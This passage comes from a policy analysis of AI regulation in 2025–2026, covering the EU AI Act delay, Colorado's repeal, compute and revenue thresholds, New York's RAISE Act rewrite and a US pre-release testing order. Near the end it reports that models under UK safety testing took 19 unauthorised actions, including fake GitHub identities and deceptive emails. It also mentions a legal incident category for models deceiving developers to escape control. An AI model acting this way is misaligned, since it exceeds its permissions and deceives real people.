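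Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to a wider worry about overregulation and cites the EU's delay as another sign of that worry. The EU reached its deal nearly two months after Colorado's working group published its proposal, so the deal can't have prompted the rewrite. The Commission's November proposal could have encouraged the rewrite, but Colorado's dispute was already 18 months old by then.

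### How the two postponements worked

Both cases are breakdowns as defined here, since legislatures postponed and weakened duties they had enacted. Colorado's was much more severe.

| | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | August 2026 and August 2027 | February 2026 |
| Postponement | One, to December 2027 and August 2028 | First to June 2026, then to January 2027 under a new law |
| Main reason for delay | Late standards and national authorities | No agreement on how to change the law |
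| Main duties | Mostly kept | Duty of care and impact assessments repealed |
| Additions | Ban on nudification tools, more power for the AI Office | A new, narrower law |

During the EU's delay, the standards bodies had to finish their work and governments had to name their authorities. If they do, the main official reason for the delay disappears. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, first postponed its law because it couldn't agree on the content, and the extra months went into negotiating a different law. Such a delay is more likely to end in repeal because it is meant to reopen the question of what companies should have to do.

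Colorado's law was also easier to replace than the EU's. The governor wanted changes, and one legislature could make them within a session. In the EU, the Commission has to propose any change, and both Parliament and a large majority of governments must approve it. The last attempt took eight months and only just met the deadline.

The EU could still weaken its rules further before they apply. When the Commission proposed the omnibus, it also began the Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of EU digital law that could lead to more changes in the second half of the Commission's term, which ends in late 2029. Those proposals could arrive just as companies have to start complying.

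## Disputes over compute and revenue thresholds

A threshold limits the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models to a few developers. Developers above it must write a safety framework, pay for testing and report incidents. Even after everyone has agreed on these duties, a company can avoid the costs if the threshold is raised far enough. Arguing for a higher threshold is also easier than arguing against the duties, because a government that wants to spare its own companies can ask for one without opposing safety testing.

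### How to estimate training compute

Most of these laws start from training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model. For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in total.

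Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. A more detailed calculation, which allows for some very long training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut is off by about 6%.

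The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. Some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few at a time. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would take about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text. It would be under the EU line despite being more than twice the size of Llama.

Regulators can check a developer's compute figure a second way, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. That is accurate enough for Llama, but not to confirm a developer's claim that a model at 8 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26.

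People can also disagree about which compute to count. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, adding up their training compute gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, giving 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Two of the laws and bills below also set a threshold in dollars. This table compares the dollar and compute thresholds using the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips, which perform close to 10^15 operations per second at their peak. Developers usually achieve 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The prices are illustrative, and the costs cover only the final training run, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

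| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $21 million | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2 | $14 million | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1 | $7 million | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The middle row looks about right for 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would cost $50 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's chief executive put the cost at "a few $10M's".

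A law might apply only to models that exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs. At $2 per chip-hour, every model over the compute threshold is also over the dollar threshold, so the dollar threshold makes no difference. At $1, a developer can use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applies. Falling prices therefore raise the effective compute threshold without a change in the law. A less precise number format can have the same effect, since it can double a chip's speed.

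### Where each rule draws the line

The table compares six versions, including the reporting rule in President Biden's revoked 2023 order. SB 1047 was a California bill on catastrophic harm that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53 is the California law that followed a year later. New York's law is the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original New York figures come from the New York State Senate's bill text, and the final ones from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

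| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Modified or distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | None | Company modifying a model takes on duties if it uses over a third of the original compute |
| Biden's order (revoked January 2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | No separate test |
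| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | None | Covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Fine-tuning counts towards 10^26 |
| New York, as signed | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Models distilled from a frontier model for over $5 million |
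| New York, final text | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Fine-tuning counts towards 10^26; no test for distilled models |

The federal testing scheme of 2026 is missing because its threshold is classified.

The EU loosened its compute threshold for modified models between the draft and final guidelines. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, described a proposal that set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines set it at a third of the compute used to train the original model, and use the fixed number only if the company can't find out that figure. A company modifying Llama 3.1 405B can therefore use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching the threshold, almost four times as much as under the proposal.

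New York's amendment replaced the compute spending threshold with a revenue threshold. According to the National Law Review, Hochul negotiated the change to match California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". That reason supports using the same test in both states, but not revenue in particular. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says the spending test would have captured a different and potentially broader set of companies. It describes the $100 million threshold as annual spending, but Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it as total spending, which fits the bill text. Under a total, a developer that had spent $100 million would have stayed above the threshold even if it later cut its spending.

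The EU and California also differ in who can change the thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so a developer worried about that figure lobbies the Commission and national governments. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but according to a California Legislature analysis it only makes recommendations, so changing the definitions requires a new law.

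### Three invented developers

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, training costs about $417 million, which the start-up's investors pay. An incumbent with $60 billion in revenue trains a model using the same amount of compute.

A third company makes a distilled model, a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one. It has 100 billion parameters and trains on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger model, with 400 billion parameters, generates a trillion of those tokens at two operations per parameter for each token, adding 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count both parts, which total 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $7.8 million.

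| Rule | Start-up | Incumbent | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All safety duties | All safety duties | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary |
| Biden's order | Reports to the government | Reports to the government | Nothing |
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports | Those, plus a safety framework | Nothing |
| New York, as signed | Covered | Covered | Nothing |
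| New York, final text | Transparency and incident reports | Those, plus a safety framework, an ownership statement and fees | Nothing |

The start-up gains the most from a revenue test. New York's original law would have given it the same duties as the incumbent, but it now has only the lighter ones. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, stresses that California requires transparency reports from every frontier developer, so the start-up isn't fully exempt. But the start-up's report doesn't need the summary of catastrophic risk assessments that Cooley says large developers must include. This difference is hard to justify by the model's danger, since both companies trained models of the same size, or by the start-up's limited means, since it spent more than ten times its revenue on a single training run.

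Under New York's original law, the distiller's model would count as a frontier model because it passes the $5 million test. But the law placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total, and the distiller would have to make 13 such models to reach that total. The rule on distillation therefore mainly affected large companies, which would have had to treat some of their smaller models as frontier models. When legislators dropped the rule, they relieved those companies much more than the small firms that copy them.

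### How many models and companies each line captures

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed a given compute threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share developers would use for training, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in past years. The table gives the median forecast for the total number of such models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

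| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar figure by a different method, forecasting about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, which weakens the support each gives the other. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, the same years they had used to build it. Erben and colleagues present much wider estimates, from 25 to 2,007 models above the EU threshold at various dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

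Counting models also overstates how many companies bear compliance costs. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, apparently up to mid-2025, from only 12 developers, including Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Mistral. A company needs only one safety framework however many models it has, so the number of companies bearing that cost grows more slowly than the forecast number of models. Some of the models may also never come onto the EU market.

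The regulator's work grows with the number of models, since developers must assess and report on each one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the EU's evaluation unit at 36 people. That would be about one person for every two models if all 77 models were covered, and three people for every two models if only the 24 above 10^26 were. New staff will help, but hiring would have to keep pace with the number of models.

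There is much less evidence on revenue tests. Brookings estimates that SB 53's revenue test covers five to eight companies. It also says that the 10^26 FLOP threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, both released before SB 53 became law. Brookings's company count may still be roughly right, because it depends on which companies can afford to train at that scale and earn over $500 million.

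### What each test is good for

Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Erben and colleagues also point out that outsiders can check it, for example through the company that rents out the chips, and that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and cost. They recommend using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Pinsent Masons quoted a comment that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less compute. Developers can also improve a trained model's answers without adding training compute, by giving it more time to reason. The AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that New York's original law would leave foreign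 developers out of its scope and give them a competitive edge. That concern is fair for foreign companies that train efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, but less so for those above it, because the law applied to models deployed in New York wherever their developers were based.

The legislators behind SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act supported spending tests. These tests spare universities and small firms, and they adjust as chips get cheaper. New York's bill valued compute at the market price of cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips couldn't avoid the threshold by reporting a low internal cost. The developer still made the estimate, which left some room to choose a favorable price. A fixed spending threshold also falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that investment in the hardware for the largest training run has been growing about threefold a year, so more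 developers will pass $100 million over time.

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because companies already keep accounts. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary. It reasonably measures which companies can afford compliance staff from sales, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. And because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing developer can release a frontier model before the heavier duties begin.

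A capability test would come closest to measuring what legislators care about. The AI Act says that benchmarks and indicators of capability should supplement the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is capable enough. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and even afterwards the results can be unclear, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge.

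I think compute works best as the first filter, with a capability test to correct it in both directions. The EU rules already formally allow this. Developers of models above the threshold can contest the presumption on capability grounds, and the Commission can add a model below it, like the distiller's. The US state laws use revenue instead of a capability test, and a capable model below 10^26 FLOP is not covered at all.

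### The pressure to raise the EU's line

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief governments in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its simplification package. In October, the study by Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year, because the existing one would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

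An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would have helped the Commission judge models by something other than compute. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

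The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability has to come down if better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute, but one meant to catch only the most advanced models of the day has to go up as the largest models grow. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that the threshold in Biden's order was meant to sit above every model then in existence, and that it was unclear whether the US would keep raising it to stay there.

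Kumar and Manning forecast that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is a manageable number for a regulator. But developers couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when they finished a model, and the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Older models would also stop being covered even though their abilities hadn't changed.

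Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have mattered a great deal in 2025. Epoch AI gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and 23 of those are below 10^26, including both of Mistral's. Many of these estimates are rough, but France's interest in a higher threshold is clear enough. The campaign is harder to describe as a breakdown of earlier support. France and Germany had voted for the Act with the 10^25 threshold in it, but in late 2023 they had argued, together with Italy, for leaving such models to self-regulation. The Act also required the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, so asking for a change was consistent with the agreement. A higher threshold would still reduce the law's reach over the companies these governments wanted to protect, whatever the technical case for it.

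## New York's RAISE Act between passage and final text

New York switched from a spending test to a revenue test as part of a much larger rewrite. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, according to Open States. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with one close to California's SB 53. She signed a compromise on 27 March 2026.

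### How a governor can change a bill after it passes

A New York governor can wait months to act on a bill the legislature has passed. The RAISE Act did not formally reach Hochul until 9 December. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on "chapter amendments" with its sponsors (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*). Under such an agreement, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

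Governor Hochul's power to veto the bill gave her leverage. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* cited sources who said a veto looked likely if her rewrite was her final offer, because legislative leaders wouldn't accept a straight copy of California's law. The two sides reached a deal, and she signed the original bill on 19 December.

The legislature then had to pass the second bill. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after signing. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the amendments reached Hochul on 20 March and that she signed them a week later, so the stricter original seems to have been in force for about eight days, too short a time to matter much. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

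### Three versions of the law

The sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, made concessions before June. The March 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers. It capped penalties at 5% of a developer's compute spending on its frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations. The version that passed had neither the audit nor the whistleblower section. It also replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which were lower for any developer that had spent over $200 million. The legislature removed both sections before Hochul became involved, although Cooley counts them among the cuts of 2026.

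| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Events that demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
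| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |

The outer columns come from the New York State Senate's texts of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as passed and of the amendments. For the middle column, Hochul's draft, the public has to rely on journalists. City & State obtained a copy, and Dayen, in The American Prospect, reported the 15 days and the flat $1 million, citing people who had read it.

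### What starts the reporting clock

The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline. They also ensured that the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay its report by prolonging its investigation. California's law gives companies 15 days and requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*.

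But the sponsors lost the argument over what companies have to report. Under the June bill, a "safety incident" could be the theft of model weights, the critical failure of a safeguard or a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final law covers a "critical safety incident", which requires actual harm in three of its four categories. For example, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth category, which doesn't require actual harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

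Suppose that in 2027 someone steals the weights of a model that can, according to tests, help people make biological weapons. On 1 March, staff notice an unusual transfer of data. On 2 March, the logs show that an intruder copied the complete weights. On 12 April, criminals use the stolen model in a cyberattack on a hospital, and patients are hurt. On 20 April, the police tell the developer that its model was used in the attack.

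| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | What the developer probably knows | What the state could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 bill | 2 March | 5 March | What the intruder took and through which account | Alert police and other developers before anyone uses the model |
| June 2025 bill, but with 15 days | 2 March | 17 March | How the intruder got in | The same, though the thief has had two weeks to make copies |
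| Final New York law | 20 April | 23 April | That the theft led to injuries | Warn other hospitals and investigate |
| California's law and Hochul's draft | 20 April | 5 May | Most details of the theft and the attack | Mainly investigate |

In this example, allowing 15 days instead of 72 hours delays the report by 12 days, while waiting for someone to get hurt delays it by 49 days. If another attack seemed imminent on 20 April, both states would require the developer to alert an authority within 24 hours, but neither would require this before the first attack, because the theft hadn't yet hurt anyone. A developer that had signed the EU code would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days, so the office could learn of it more than six weeks before New York officials.

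Developers can file the 72-hour report before they finish investigating and correct it later. The report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a safety incident, a short description and, under the act's final text, whether it involved internal use of the model.

Hochul had an argument for a narrower definition. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is fair for models acting without a user's request, since AI agents do many unexpected things and a company would have to judge which ones suggested a greater danger. It is less convincing for stolen weights, because a theft is a fairly clear event. Gounardes' spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors wrote that provision to close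 a loophole they saw in California's law. The sponsors gave it up in the December negotiations.

### Smaller fines and no release ban

Even before the cut, the maximum penalties were small for the largest companies. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in $30 million in less than five hours and $3 million in about 26 minutes. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

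Two other changes weakened enforcement. The June bill let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a developer from violating the law, while the penalties section of the final version mentions only fines. That section also names only large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue still has to report incidents within 72 hours, but the section provides no fine if it doesn't.

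The final text dropped the June bill's strongest provision, the release ban. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included a company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban would also have applied to some models that the public never saw. The final text also dropped the developer's duties to put appropriate safeguards in place and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

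The ban resembled the Seoul promise, except that a court, rather than the company, could have decided whether a risk was too high. The bill didn't define "unreasonable", so a developer couldn't be sure beforehand that a release was legal. The AI Alliance warned that the bill would effectively block open-source frontier models because their developers would be liable for later uses they couldn't control. But if someone else used a model to cause harm, the developer would be responsible under the bill only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

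The final law replaces the ban with a weaker requirement that large developers comply with their published safety frameworks, and they can be fined if they don't. If a company's framework says it won't release a certain kind of model, the state can enforce that promise. But the company writes the framework and can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

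### What the amendments added

The rewrite also gave New York some powers that the June bill lacked. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, will receive the incident reports and publish a yearly summary from 2028. Large developers must pay for the office's work and file a statement of who owns them, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

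The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, a power that California's law does not give its agencies. It might be able to require developers to report stolen model weights even if the theft has not hurt anyone, though a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately left out that requirement.

City & State points out two smaller gains for the sponsors. Developers must explain how they "handle" risks, where the governor's draft used "approach", and must do so "in detail".

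### Who lobbied for what

Opponents of the bill wanted different things. In May 2025, before it passed, nine signatories, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Business Software Alliance, asked legislators to reconsider it. They favoured industry best practices, safety research and enforcement of existing laws, according to their letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice later called for a veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on advertisements against this and other New York bills.

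Tech:NYC, the local industry association, asked for a law like California's. But Lapowsky reported in a December 2025 Transformer article that Hochul's draft went further than the association wanted. Her unnamed sources said Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that the draft didn't reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources are right, Hochul wasn't simply copying the association's requests, although she may have been responding to other opponents.

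Leading the Future is a political campaign group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It released its first advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week that Hochul proposed her rewrite. According to Fox News, Bores took this as a warning to the governor that the group might target her next.

Supporters lobbied too. More than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul that The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organised, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received backed the bill. Transformer also cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it. Both sides helped Hochul raise money for her re-election. Bores co-hosted an event that brought in almost $250,000, while Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held their own fundraisers. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no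 impact on government decisions, and the timing of the fundraisers can't establish whether that is true.

### Capitulation or a common standard

When Hochul's draft became public, Gounardes wrote that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of large technology companies and venture capitalists. The draft gave these opponents of the bill much of what they had asked for, and Hochul initially treated it as her best offer.

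Supporters of matching California argued that developers shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. Julie Samuels, who heads Tech:NYC, said that two similar state laws would amount to a national standard while Congress failed to act. This is a good reason to use the same definitions and report forms, but a weaker one to drop the release ban, since a company could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter one. A New York law that only repeated California's duties would add little beyond a second state able to punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

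After the deal, the sponsors presented the result as a victory. Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's final law does go further than SB 53, California's law, on the deadline, the repeat penalties and the new office. But it is weaker on whistleblowers, because California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. They welcomed having similar laws in two large states, and OpenAI called the combination "a big step in the right direction" while still preferring a federal standard. The legislature had already agreed to the rewrite by then, so their statements are evidence of support for the compromise rather than the June bill.

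This was a breakdown for the legislature, which passed a release ban and a broad duty to report warning signs, then gave up both under the threat of a veto. Hochul's position is harder to classify, because she had not publicly endorsed the June bill before proposing to replace it. Gounardes said in January that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach and that he would try to fix this in future.

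## The 2026 US dispute over government testing before release

In 2026 the White House considered a voluntary scheme that would let the government test a model for some weeks before its developer shared it with others. This was much milder than the ban on dangerous releases that New York's legislature gave up. Most leading developers already let a federal office test their models, but the order setting up the scheme still nearly failed.

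### The testing companies had already accepted

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had been partners since 2024 and had recently renegotiated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Five leading developers, not including Meta, had therefore accepted federal testing before release.

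NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over versions with few or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But the announcement doesn't specify how long a developer should wait for results, which left open how much testing could delay a release.

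Meanwhile, Anthropic's Mythos model had changed attitudes in Washington. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to release the model publicly because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. David Sacks agreed that the worries about Mythos were legitimate but thought government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping such models from the public.

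### From a cancelled ceremony to a signed order

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements with three more developers |
| 20 May | The White House invites company leaders to a signing the next afternoon |
| 21 May | Trump cancels about three hours before the ceremony |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order with a window of up to 30 days |
| June | The government restricts two Anthropic models |
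| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that it will limit access to GPT-5.6 at first |
| 4 August | Officials go through the finished framework with companies |

Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump to cancel. Semafor credited Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, who appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios reported that all three men spoke with Trump between the evening before the ceremony and the next morning. Musk denied lobbying and wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump also came after the cancellation.

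The evidence is strongest for Sacks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official as saying that Sacks called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". It is less clear whether he had opposed the order all along or withdrew his support at the last moment. One of Axios' sources said he hated the order, but Pigman reports that officials had believed he supported it until the night before the signing.

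Reports also differed on whether 90 days was a minimum or a maximum. The day before the cancellation, Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, described a draft under which developers would share models "at least 90 days" before public release, crediting Axios. The draft that Gizmodo printed allows "up to 90 days". An earlier version may have set a minimum, but the leaked text is better evidence than a summary.

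### How the scheme works

The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help make biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

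A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems.

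The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many news reports described them as a period before public release. It sets no length for the partner stage, so if a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, the public would wait 60 days.

Developers face no penalty for staying out, and the order keeps the draft's sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to require licences lawfully. The order also doesn't specify what officials should do if they find that a model is dangerous. Before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the draft would postpone that question.

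The NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this arrangement in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outside expert can catch the NSA's errors. It proposes publishing the criteria for trusted partners and adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, though it accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources.

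The order does not name CAISI, the office that already had agreements with the companies, and gives its parent institute only a consulting role. Later in June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), released by the Office of Senator Budd, defended CAISI's work and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the office. Companies that had agreed to tests by a standards office now faced a scheme in which the security agencies made the final decisions.

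### What a window costs

Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If each model came from a different company, every company would be releasing one about every 90 days. Suppose one company is 45 days ahead of a rival that doesn't take part in testing, and the whole testing window is added to the leading company's schedule.

| Window | Share of a 90-day release interval | Position against the rival | Models under review at once, at six per three months |
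|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 31 days ahead | About 1 |
| 30 days | 33% | 15 days ahead | 2 |
| 90 days | 100% | 45 days behind | 6 |

With a 90-day window, the developer would finish each model's successor by the time it could release the model. It could still release a model every 90 days, since the wait delays every release equally. But its customers would always be using a model one generation behind its best, while the rival's customers wouldn't. If the rival also waited, the developer would keep its 45-day lead. A voluntary window can therefore put a participant at a greater disadvantage than a compulsory window of the same length.

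The delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer was still running its own final checks. In June, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to work out whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. But in August, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Tests of a near-final version are more informative, but the developer has less of its own work left to do while they run.

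### What testers can do in that time

There is little public evidence on this. NIST describes CAISI's methods but doesn't say how long its evaluations take, and Frazier and Rozenshtein call it an open question whether CAISI has the resources to review every model that might be waiting in a 90-day window. CAISI has done 40 evaluations, an average of one or two a month since its first partnerships in 2024, but one model may need several.

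In 14 days, a team with its tests ready could probably run them on versions of a model with and without safeguards, but it would have little time to investigate unexpected results. The UK's AI Security Institute got such results in July, when it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. In early August the researchers still didn't fully understand why, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

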